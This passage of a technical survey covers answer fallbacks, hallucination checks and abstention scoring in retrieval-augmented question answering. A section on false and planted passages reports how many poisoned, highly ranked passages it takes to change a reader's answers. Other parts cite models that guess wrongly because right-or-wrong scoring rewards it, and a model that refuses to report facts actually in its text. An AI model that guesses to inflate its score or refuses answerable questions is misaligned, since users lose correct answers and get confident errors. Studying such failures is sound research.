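Fajcik and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the classifier chooses by score between the extractive reader's best span and the generated answer, without rescoring spans. It scored 52.85 on Natural Questions and 69.34 on TriviaQA, 2.2 and 0.2 points above generation.

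Using a score also has drawbacks. It requires fitting weights on questions with known answers, and probably fitting them again after changing a reader or the retriever. R2-D2 also needs the generative reader's probabilities, which a model behind an API may not provide, while a string test or UnitedQA's vote needs only the answers. If a classifier can choose free text, the answer is no longer guaranteed to come from the passages. A system could restore that guarantee by running a string test on the classifier's choice and returning the best span if the test fails. This might keep part of the classifier's gain on TriviaQA, but Fajcik and colleagues didn't test it.

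### The cost of a second model

R2-D2 took 6.16 seconds per question with both readers, compared with 2.70 seconds with the generative reader alone. Running the extractive reader added 0.35 seconds. Most of the other 3.11 seconds was spent calculating the generative reader's probability for each proposed span. Skipping that step and choosing between the two readers' own answers would take about 3.05 seconds, 13% longer than generation alone. These times come from an unoptimised program that ran the readers one after the other on a single graphics card.

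With a string test, the extractive reader would run only when the generated answer does not appear in the context, which is rare enough to make the average delay negligible. UnitedQA, by contrast, needs about three times the computation of a single generative reader.

Training a separate extractive model adds to the compute required. Fajcik and colleagues trained their extractive reader on 128 passages per question using 16 graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each, and their generative reader on one 48 GB card. Joint training avoids the need for a second model.

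As generative models have grown, running a separate extractor alongside them has come to add relatively less computation. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a small extractor that selects relevant passages from research papers. On 100 annotated examples, it reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model tested, which was at least a thousand times larger. The extractor also often returned nothing when a text was irrelevant, whereas some of the language models selected text anyway.

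Small extractors do less well at answering questions. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored far higher than the extractive reader it replaced. Depending on the dataset and method, the extractive reader left 16% to 38% of questions unanswered, while Claude left 2% to 18%. When R2-D2 appeared, its extractive and generative readers were about equally accurate on Natural Questions, so the extractive reader's estimates were useful. An extractor that is much weaker than the generative model is less likely to be right when the two disagree.

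### Replacing a large language model's answer

Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023), in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for LLMs Generated Answers*, tried the replacement on a large language model. They had gpt-3.5-turbo answer 6,980 search questions from memory, then searched a collection of passages using each question together with its generated answer. The same model extracted a concise answer from the best passage and compared it with the generated one. It classified the two answers as agreeing for 83.8% of questions and differing for 9.0%, and labelled the other 7.2% as unrelated to the question.

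The researchers then compared the generated and extracted answers themselves, for 20 questions with each label:

| Model's judgement | Generated answer better | Extracted answer better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers agree (supported) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The answers differ (contradicted) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Unrelated to the question | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The case for replacement is strongest when the two answers contradict each other. Even this result is tentative, because a split as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 7% of the time if neither kind of answer were better. Huo and colleagues also see a clear advantage for extraction when the answers are unrelated, but a split of 8 to 5 could easily occur by chance. If the results are taken at face value, replacing only the contradicted answers would improve about 3% of all answers, after subtracting those it made worse.

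This test differs from backing off in two ways. First, the generated answers came from memory, so part of the benefit of replacing them comes from having a passage to read. Second, the "extractive" reader was a prompted language model that could write anything. The researchers inspected 90 cases and found six mistakes, two of which added information that was not in the passage. When asked about the average pay of a certified management accountant in Idaho, the reader gave a figure of $119,869 that the passage didn't contain.

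An extracted answer can also be supported but less useful. For "what company makes infusion", the generated answer named four manufacturers of infusion products, while the extracted answer named only Fresenius Kabi, the one company mentioned in the passage.

Rony, Süß and colleagues (2023), in *CarExpert*, replaced answers by score in a question-answering system for BMW cars. It runs an extractive reader alongside GPT-3.5 and returns whichever answer is closer to the retrieved paragraphs. If x is the answer, y a paragraph and d(x, y) the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, the closeness is

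1 − d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|),

averaged over the paragraphs, where the bars denote length. Rony and colleagues found that this measure selected better answers than similarity to the question did. With equal costs for all edits, however, it would favour long answers. A span of 20 characters copied exactly from a paragraph of 500 would score only 0.04, because the other 480 characters all count as edits. The system assigns different weights to different edits, which may reduce this bias.

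No later study seems to have repeated the replacement test with a current model. In a follow-up, *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering* (2023), the same three researchers split each answer into statements and had the model edit only those that a passage contradicted. They checked 100 statements that the model had labelled as contradicted and found that only 61 of the labels were right. One wrong label marked a statement about dentists' pay as contradicted by a passage about the pay of forensic pathologists. The damage was limited because the model often returned a wrongly labelled statement unchanged when asked to correct it. A fallback that swaps in a span would have replaced the statement.

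Other work has moved towards smaller corrections. *RAC* (2024) checks each statement before correcting it, because correcting statements that were already right introduced new errors. In an example from *FastDC* (2026), an answer dates a museum's opening to 1997, but the retrieved evidence gives 1998. The editing model changes the year and keeps the rest of the sentence, including the museum's location. Replacing the answer with a span containing only the date would have lost the location.

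## Does a missing span show that an answer is wrong?

Dropping and backing off both rely on a string test, which treats an answer as a hallucination if it occurs in none of the passages. The test is not fully reliable, because some right answers are missing from the passages and some wrong answers appear in them. The shares in the table come from Chen and colleagues' results for a FiD reader with 100 passages, scored by exact match (EM).

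| Case | Example | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and right | "Germany", where a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 | 52.1% | 70.8% |
| Present and wrong | "Billy Bailey" as the last person executed in the United States, where a passage says he was the last person hanged there | 44.5% | 23.0% |
| Absent and right | "60%", where the passage has "sixty percent" | 0.4% | 1.6% |
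| Absent and wrong | "guitar-electric transmission" | 3.0% | 4.6% |

By this count, an answer that fails the string test is usually wrong, but only about 6% of the wrong answers on Natural Questions and 17% on TriviaQA fail it, because the rest are spans of some passage. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a similar result for a FiD reader on Natural Questions, where just over 5% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones were missing from the passages.

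Because EM rejects some correct answers, such as "60%" for "sixty percent", the third row is too small and the fourth too large.

### Right answers that are not in the passages

Castel and colleagues checked by hand how often this happens. They took models trained on 1,024 examples and looked at questions where the most probable span matched the accepted answer but the greedy answer didn't. From these they sampled up to 20 questions per dataset and judged the greedy answers by meaning:

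| Judgement | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 51.9% |
| Correct, but missing from the accepted answers | 17.6% |
| Correct paraphrase that is not a span | 23.6% |
| Correct, with added information that is not in the passage | 6.9% |

Of the supposed errors, 48.1% were correct, and 30.5% were correct but weren't spans. The paraphrases included "60%" for "sixty percent" and "he shamed him" for "shamed". In the last group, a model wrote "Queen Elizabeth II" where the passage had only "the Queen".

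These figures also show that the string test was mistaken about at least 37% of the answers missing from the passage in this sample. That minimum (30.5 of every 82.4 missing answers) assumes that every incorrect answer was missing, and the share was higher if some incorrect answers were spans.

The sample isn't typical of all out-of-context answers, because it includes only questions where the best span was right. For the same reason, a fallback that returned this span would do little harm here. Changing "60%" back to "sixty percent" would lose nothing, though replacing "Queen Elizabeth II" with "the Queen" would lose a useful detail. Dropping the answer would leave the user without one.

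Other studies also suggest that EM overcounts errors. In *Evidentiality-guided Generation*, 23 of 50 apparent errors by a FiD reader were due to annotation problems, such as incomplete lists of accepted answers or ambiguous questions. *CLEV* (2025), a study of methods for evaluating free-form answers, found that EM almost never accepted a wrong answer but had false-negative rates of 17.0% to 34.7%.

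### Answers that no single span can give

Unlike paraphrases, some correct answers have no matching span in the text, because the reader has to infer them. *Sufficient Context* gives the example of the question "What country does Ali live in?" and a text that says Ali lives in Paris, which could be the one in France or the one in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the answer is almost certainly France, though the word "France" doesn't appear.

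Counts cause the same difficulty. One question in the study is how many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. A reader has to compare lists of winners year by year, and the total may not be written anywhere. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, a passage can give the date and place of an eclipse without containing the word "yes".

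The string test is unreliable for these questions even when the string is present. The word "no" or the number "3" will probably occur somewhere in 100 passages, whatever the question. When the question is which of two bands has more members, the passages will usually name both bands, so the right and wrong answers both pass the test.

If a correct count fails the test, backing off replaces it with a span that can't be the answer. The published accuracy losses from fallbacks barely measure this problem, because Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask for names, dates and other short phrases that a passage can supply. A system that has to count, compare or combine facts would probably lose more accuracy.

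### Wrong answers that are in the passages

To find out when readers rely on memory instead of the text, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, altered the text. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset.
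3. Keep only the questions that the reader answered correctly with the original passage.
4. Record whether the reader now gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In one example, the question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and the altered passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. The correct answer according to the passage is "Taiwan", but the model answered "Germany".

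The memorisation ratio measures how often this happens. If pₒ is the share of original answers and pₛ the share of substitutes,

memorisation ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

In one test on Natural Questions, pₒ was 17% and pₛ was 47%, so the ratio was 17/64, or about 27%. The ratio leaves out the other 36% of answers, which fell into neither group.

The generative readers were T5 models trained with one retrieved passage per question. A reader trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. For questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

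A string test can easily catch memorised answers of this kind, because the experiment has removed them from the passage. An extractive reader can't write them, and its memorisation ratio was close to zero. But on questions it had answered correctly before the researchers changed the name, it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time. This rose to 27% on NewsQA, which it hadn't trained on.

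Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers from the extractive reader and classed 65% as random spans of the passage. Another 25% referred to the substitute in a different form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and 10% referred to the original answer. In one example of a random span, the model was asked for the number of farmers in the United States and returned 757,900, the number of agricultural workers.

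Some of these errors may be due to the altered passages, which don't always make sense. People marking the answers chose the substitute 82% of the time in altered passages, and the original answer 91% of the time in unaltered ones. Still, all of the extractive reader's answers would pass a string test. Returning only spans got rid of the memorised answers but not the misreadings.

In a sample of 40 answers from the generative reader that were neither the original nor the substitute, 47.5% were inventions, such as "the oiled bird" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken), and 17.5% were random spans. A string test would catch the inventions but accept the random spans.

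### Memorised answers become rare with 100 passages

Chen and colleagues repeated the substitution experiment with FiD readers, altering the answer in all the retrieved passages, and found much less memorisation. On Natural Questions, a reader trained and tested with a single passage had a memorisation ratio of 14.1%. With 100 passages the ratio was 3.6%, and on TriviaQA it was 8.5%.

The difference seems to come more from training than from the number of passages the reader has at test time. A reader trained with 100 passages but given only one at test time had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions. The single best passage contained an accepted answer for only 48.5% of questions, so a reader trained with one passage often has to produce an answer that isn't in it. With 100 passages, the figure was 88.7%, so copying usually works. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that readers relied more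 on memory when their training passages were less relevant.

The two studies are therefore compatible, and Chen and colleagues' setting is closer to the systems in which researchers have tested fallbacks. The string test is best at catching answers that override the passages from memory, but a FiD reader with a good retriever rarely makes that error. Most of its remaining errors are spans from the passages, so they pass the test.

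When none of the 100 passages contained an accepted answer, the reader still copied a span from them most of the time. EM counts all of these spans as wrong, but they all pass the string test.

The reader also copied when the passage no longer supported the answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, Chen and colleagues changed "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "did not win", "might win" or "will win". They made similar changes for other questions. For about 15% of questions, their rules could change every sentence containing the answer in all 100 passages. On those questions, the reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time after a negation, 84% after "might" and 87% after "will". A string test would accept "1995" in every version of the Bills passage, because the year is still in the text.

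### Why 100 passages make accidental matches likely

The more text a system searches, the more likely it is to find a wrong answer somewhere in it. Suppose a particular wrong answer has a probability p of occurring in any one passage, and the passages are independent. The probability that it occurs in at least one of N passages is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 1%, the probability is 1% with one passage, about 10% with 10 and 63% with 100. If p is 3%, it reaches 95% with 100 passages.

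Real passages aren't independent, because those retrieved for one question tend to repeat the same names. The formula therefore gives too high a value for a given p. But the same overlap raises p for the wrong answers a reader is most likely to give. A question about a football match retrieves passages full of players, clubs and years, any of which could be a plausible wrong answer. Wrong answers are most likely to appear in the passages when they are short. In a TriviaQA example from Xu and colleagues, "Barcelona" refers to a football club in one place and a tennis club in another.

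Figures in *Evidentiality-guided Generation* show how much the amount of text matters:

| Where the string test searches | Right answers that fail | Wrong answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved passages | 0.5% | just over 5% |
| Top 10 passages | 4% | 21% |

Searching only the top 10 passages would catch about four times as many wrong answers, but it would reject eight times as many right ones.

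Running the string test only on the passages to which the reader attends most would be closer to how the reader works, though none of these studies tried this. On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages named the answer. Chen and colleagues substituted a different answer in all of these except the three to which the reader attended most. The reader gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute 12%. So it relied mainly on a few passages, while the string test accepts a match in any of the 100.

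Even a match in the right passage can be accidental. *Evidentiality-guided Generation* examined 20 training questions for which one of the top three passages contained the accepted answer. In 30% of cases, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for it. One question asked who enforced the Pendleton Act, an 1883 law on government jobs. The passage named the correct answer, the United States Civil Service Commission, but said only that the law's author later chaired the commission.

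### Asking whether the passages support the answer

A support check asks whether the passages entail the answer, meaning that someone who relied on the passages alone would conclude that it answers the question. A system can do this in three steps:

1. Combine the question and the generated answer into a statement, such as "Tom Hale ran the library before Ana Ruiz".
2. Give the statement and the passages to a checking model.
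3. Keep the answer if the model finds the statement supported, and use the fallback if it doesn't.

Unlike a string test, a perfect checker would accept "60%" and "France" in the examples above. It would reject "New York" as Bob's birthplace if the passage said only that Bob's mother was born there.

Real checkers make many mistakes. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks them on 11 datasets of statements and source documents with human labels. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements that a checker keeps and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Guessing would score 50%. In November 2026, the best published average across the datasets was 79.5%.

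Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report an almost identical score for a checker their company sells, which combines the judgements of three models. The checker kept 81.9% of the supported statements and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of the three models, used alone, was more lenient, keeping 89.1% and catching 66.6%.

Accuracy varied widely between datasets. On LFQA, which contains long answers to questions, the combined checker kept 89.9% of supported statements and caught 88.7% of unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, which has questions written by specialists, the rates were 60.5% and 59.5%. Accuracy was about 3.5 points lower for documents of at least 800 words than for those under 200. A hundred passages of 100 words total 10,000 words, so checking an answer against all of them may be harder still.

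Some of the apparent mistakes are faults in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 above. They found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and that of MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, rose from 73.4 to 81.2. (The score is macro F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two labels.)

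Many of the ambiguous cases raise the same questions as a paraphrased answer. One depended on whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and another on whether "1000" is an acceptable way to write 1000.3. A string test decides such cases without considering meaning, whereas a checker has to make a judgement on which people also disagree.

#### What would change if a support check triggered the fallback

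The fallback would run far more often. The table estimates the effect on 1,000 Natural Questions answers, of which 525 are right and 475 wrong by Chen and colleagues' figures. It assumes that the passages support every right answer and no wrong one, and that a checker performs as well on these answers as Hobbs and Hinson's did on its benchmark. The last column gives the share of replacements that must be right for backing off to match plain generation.

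| Trigger | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Right replacements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String test | 30 | 4 | 12% |
| Support check, average rates | 367 | 95 | 21% |
| Support check, LFQA rates | 421 | 53 | 11% |

A support check at the average rates would catch about 12 times as many wrong answers as the string test, but it would also reject over 20 times as many right ones. The first assumption is too generous because EM rejects some answers that the passages support. A good checker would keep these, so the true number of catches would be lower.

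The replacement would also have to come from somewhere other than the decoder's attention. When a generated answer is a span, the attention probably falls on the place the decoder copied the words from, so attention extraction would often return the same wrong answer. The attention-based fallback suits a string test because that test picks out answers that the model failed to copy. A support check mostly picks out answers that the model copied from the wrong place, so it calls for a second reader or for withholding the answer.

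A support check also rejects right answers that go beyond the passages. In *Sufficient Context*, the leading language models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context wasn't sufficient. Some of the correct answers were guesses at yes-or-no questions, but others used information the models had learned in training, alone or combined with the text. An operator who wants every answer to have a source may accept losing these answers, but a lack of support in the passages doesn't show that an answer is false.

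An entailment model is not always much better than string matching either. The same study tested ways of judging whether a context was sufficient, using 115 deliberately difficult question-context pairs. Searching for an accepted answer's string agreed with the human labels 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for an 11-billion-parameter entailment model and 93.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not see the accepted answer. The task differs from checking a generated answer, but the results suggest that the choice of checker matters at least as much as the decision to use one.

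### False and planted passages

Both kinds of check rely on the passages being true. If a passage contains a false statement, whether planted or accidental, extraction copies it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a substitute in every passage that named it, the FiD reader with 100 passages gave the original answer only 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions and 4.9% on TriviaQA.

An attacker would rarely control every passage. When Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that named the answer, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. Since both answers appeared in equal numbers of passages, they conclude that the reader used its parametric knowledge to choose between them.

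This protection is weaker when the altered passages rank highly. Altering a random quarter of the passages, about four per question, changed roughly 8% of the answers, while altering the same number of top-ranked passages changed about 30%. One planted page that a retriever ranks highly is therefore more dangerous than several that it ranks low.

Parametric knowledge also offers some protection against absurd answers. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with entities of the wrong type. When a name replaced a date or number, the memorisation ratio was at least 83% for questions whose answers had occurred in training. The reader was more likely to give the substituted answer when one kind of name replaced another, as when the United Nations replaced Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

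Backing off can undo this protection. In the First World War example, the model answers "Germany" although the passage says "Taiwan". Because "Germany" is no longer in the passage, the fallback replaces it with a span. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that, in the language models it examined, an attention head that normally locates the answer still focused on the altered words when the model answered from memory. A fallback that selects spans by attention would therefore probably return "Taiwan". A support check would also wrongly favor "Taiwan", because the passage supports it and contradicts "Germany".

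But a model that resists false passages will also resist true ones that contain new information. Chen and colleagues replaced outdated answers with newer ones in every passage for 55 questions, and the reader kept the old answer for 8 of them. The reader that gave the old number of Cracker Barrel restaurants made the same error. The fallback was right to overrule it in that case, but the string test can't distinguish it from the "Germany" case.

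Training can reduce the reliance on memory, but it also weakens this protection. Longpre and colleagues added examples with substituted answers to the training set, which cut the memorisation ratio on the original training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. EM rose by 7.1 points on Natural Questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 on NewsQA, but fell by about 6 on the training questions. A reader trained this way learns to follow a passage even when it states that the United States declared war on Taiwan, so it would presumably also be more likely to repeat a planted answer.

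## When is no answer better than an extracted one?

Dropping is a form of abstention, since the system gives no answer when the generated one isn't in the passages. Exact match (EM) scores both a blank and a wrong answer as zero, so backing off can never score below dropping, even if it picks its spans at random. But a wrong answer can be worse than none for a user who acts on it.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

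Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same point about any test that scores a right answer as one and everything else as zero. A guess that might be right has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always gets zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Models with retrieval also score best by guessing when a search turns up nothing conclusive. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

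In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers had four leading models each answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models. It also lowered their accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

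Dropping has the same problem, because EM counts only the right answers that are lost. By the earlier estimates for BART-large with joint training, dropping removes about 200 wrong answers and 24 right ones on the full Natural Questions test set, and 852 wrong and 415 right on TriviaQA.

### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If a replacement has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

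p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero, and so better than a blank, when

p > c/(1 + c).

The penalty c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with leaving the answer blank. EM sets c to 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. If c is 1, answering is justified only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and if c is 3, more than 75%. The appropriate value depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

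Solving the same inequality for c shows that a replacement is worthwhile only when the penalty is below p/(1 − p). For BART-large with joint training, an estimated 9.8% of replacements were right on Natural Questions and 30.9% on TriviaQA, so backing off is worthwhile only below a penalty of about 0.11 and 0.45, respectively. Dropping also beats plain generation once the penalty exceeds about 0.12 on Natural Questions and 0.49 on TriviaQA.

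The table gives the scores per 100 questions on the full test sets when a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds (c = 1).

| Strategy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 11.7 | 46.2 |
| Keeping everything | 6.9 | 42.3 |
| Backing off | 6.8 | 41.9 |
| Attention extraction | 0.1 | 34.4 |

Dropping wins on both datasets, despite having a lower EM than backing off. These figures are based on the assumptions that Xu and colleagues used the same models and matching rules throughout and that their out-of-context rates apply to the jointly trained reader.

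The result for Natural Questions would hold even if those rates were far off. With 22 right replacements, half of the replacements would be right only if the reader had produced 44 out-of-context answers, or 1.2% of the total, instead of the reported 6.2%. On TriviaQA, the 391 right replacements would be half of the group if the rate were 6.9% instead of 11.2%. A rate that low is possible, since Chen and colleagues' FiD reader had a rate of 6.2% on TriviaQA, but a different reader would also have a different number of right replacements. EM adds to the uncertainty because it counts correct rewordings as wrong, which makes the replacements look worse than they are.

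*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) already uses a penalty of 1, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions. The models had no documents or search tools and were told to answer only if confident. Only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but about 49% wrong, which implies a score of around −10.

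A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. A penalty discourages bad guesses, but a system can score respectably without being useful, so it helps to also report how often it answers. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scoring for models that read retrieved text, and separately measures whether they abstain when neither the text nor the model's memory is reliable.

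### Abstaining by confidence

The 9.8% and 30.9% figures are averages. Some replacements are probably much more likely to be right than others, and the same is true of generated answers, including those that pass the string test. If a system can estimate how likely each answer is to be right, it can answer when the estimate is above c/(1 + c) and abstain otherwise.

A risk–coverage curve shows what happens as this threshold changes. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. *SURE-RAG* (2026) writes it as

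coverage(τ) = |A(τ)| / N,

where N is the number of questions and A(τ) is the set of questions whose score is at least the threshold τ. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For an invented example, take six answers in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the system stops here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 1 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 2 of 6 | 0% |
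| 0.70 | Wrong | 3 of 6 | 33% |
| 0.65 | Right | 4 of 6 | 25% |
| 0.60 | Right | 5 of 6 | 20% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 6 of 6 | 33% |

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the system gives five answers and scores 4 − 1 = 3. Answering everything would score 2. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 0.75, so the system gives only the top two answers and scores 2, whereas answering everything would score −2.

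The area under the curve, which is its average height, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is about 0.19 in this example, and lower is better. But a good ranking is not enough to set the threshold. If every confidence in the table were 0.2 higher, the order and the area would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept the last wrong answer.

Dropping gives a single point on such a graph. On Natural Questions, it reduces coverage from 100% to 93.8% and risk from 46.6% to 43.7%. On TriviaQA, coverage falls to 88.8% and risk from 28.9% to 24.0%. The string test can't lower risk further, because every remaining answer passes it. With a confidence threshold, an operator can lower risk as far as needed by answering fewer questions. Xu and colleagues don't report their reader's confidence, so it is unclear whether withholding its 224 least confident answers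 on Natural Questions would have removed more errors than withholding the 224 that were out of context.

#### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Longpre and colleagues also used their altered passages to test whether confidence falls when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. They compared a T5 reader's confidence on each original passage and its altered version. If the changes had no effect, confidence would be higher on the original about 50% of the time. It was higher 74% of the time on questions from the training set, 64% on new questions with unfamiliar answers and 69% on NewsQA.

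Confidence was a weaker signal for memorised answers. On the training questions, the reader's confidence fell in 63% of the cases where it repeated the original answer, compared with 87% of those where it gave an entirely different answer. A string test catches memorised answers but accepts random spans, so the two tests might work well together.

These percentages don't show how well a threshold would work in practice. The researchers could compare two versions of the same passage, but a deployed system gets only one and has to decide whether a confidence of, say, 0.6 is low.

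They also object that abstention only replaces wrong answers with no answers, and that the model still ignores the passage. In the Cracker Barrel example, dropping the outdated figure protects the user from an error but withholds the newer figure, which the attention-extracted span would supply. If an operator could recognise such cases, replacing the answer would be better in those cases, even with a high penalty.

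### Abstaining when the context is insufficient

Retrieval can make a model abstain less often. In *Sufficient Context*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the text often contains the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers to many questions that the text didn't have enough information to answer.

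The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Under the penalty rule, abstaining on all such questions would therefore improve a model's score only if each wrong answer lost it at least 0.5 points for the model at 35%, or 1.6 points for the model at 62%.

The study instead combined two signals:

1. The model estimates the probability that its answer is right. The researchers asked proprietary models for their two most likely answers with probabilities. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct.
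2. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression combines the estimate and the label into a predicted risk of error.
4. The system abstains if the prediction is on the wrong side of a threshold that the operator chooses.

On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label to the confidence estimate raised the accuracy of the answers Gemini 1.5 Pro gave by over 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B, the gain was over 10 points at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, a harder dataset where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the regression gave the label no weight, so the result was the same as with confidence alone.

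The researchers also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. These models often gave more right answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Context can also be partly sufficient. *CLADE* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 856 biomedical questions. Some passages named only the broad family the answer belonged to, such as a group of diseases instead of the exact disease. The models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often with these passages than with passages that didn't address the question. An extractive fallback would do poorly here too, because the best span it could return would name only the family.

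### Instructions not to make things up

The easiest way to get a language model to abstain is to tell it to do so when it lacks the answer. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the downside of such an instruction. They inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and varied the length of the text and the position of the facts. Each of four models took 100 quizzes of 30 questions with a standard prompt and 100 with a stricter one. Both prompts asked for answers based on the story. The stricter one also told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

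The table gives the percentage of correct responses, first for the standard prompt and then for the stricter one. Faithfulness measures whether the model avoided inventing an answer.

| Model | Facts stated in the text | Inferences from the text | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4 / 98.0 | 98.5 / 98.9 | 86.5 / 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 / 90.3 | 95.8 / 92.1 | 74.1 / 89.8 |
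| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7 / 78.8 | 58.5 / 58.0 | 83.2 / 82.4 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4 / 98.7 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 86.7 / 91.2 |

The instruction worked well for Deepseek, which invented less and lost almost nothing. It made little difference to Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT-5-mini invented much less, but it also refused to report facts that were in the text. When the text was at the model's maximum length, its score fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences, while its faithfulness rose from 73% to 90%.

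The penalty rule shows roughly when that trade is worthwhile. If the three kinds of question are equally common and every lost correct answer became a refusal, the instruction is worth using with ChatGPT-5-mini when the penalty for an invented answer is above about 0.6 points across all text lengths, but at the maximum length the penalty must be above about 2.2 points.

Faithfulness alone would not reveal this drawback, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 4, which was very good at declining questions without enough evidence but also declined some it could have answered.

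#### Missing and misleading passages

An instruction to abstain helps most when the passages contain nothing about the answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with five passages. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by changing the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the other four had no answer. The right response to both was to abstain.

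When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but an average of 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were right. The instruction applies only when there is too little information to answer, and a false passage contains enough.

The table compares five ways of deciding when to abstain. The figures are the percentage of questions answered.

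| Method | Good passages | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 91.7 | 58.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3 | 41.6 |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Abstain if the answer from memory differs | 33.4 | 13.3 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 54.7 | 14.0 |

With good passages, the plain instruction removed 378 answers, of which 54% were wrong and 46% were right. On those questions alone, the instruction therefore improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.85 points.

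The last two methods ask the model the same question again without passages and, if the model is confident in that answer, use it as a check. They resist misleading text much better, but they also treat useful new information as a conflict. Comparing the two answers made the models refuse about half of the questions they had answered correctly with the plain instruction. Checking the passages for contradictions reduced this to 31%. Neither method improved the ranking of answers by confidence. The area under the risk–coverage curve was about 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the instruction alone. Setiawan treats both methods as diagnostic tests and doesn't recommend deploying them.

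These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

### A deployed filter

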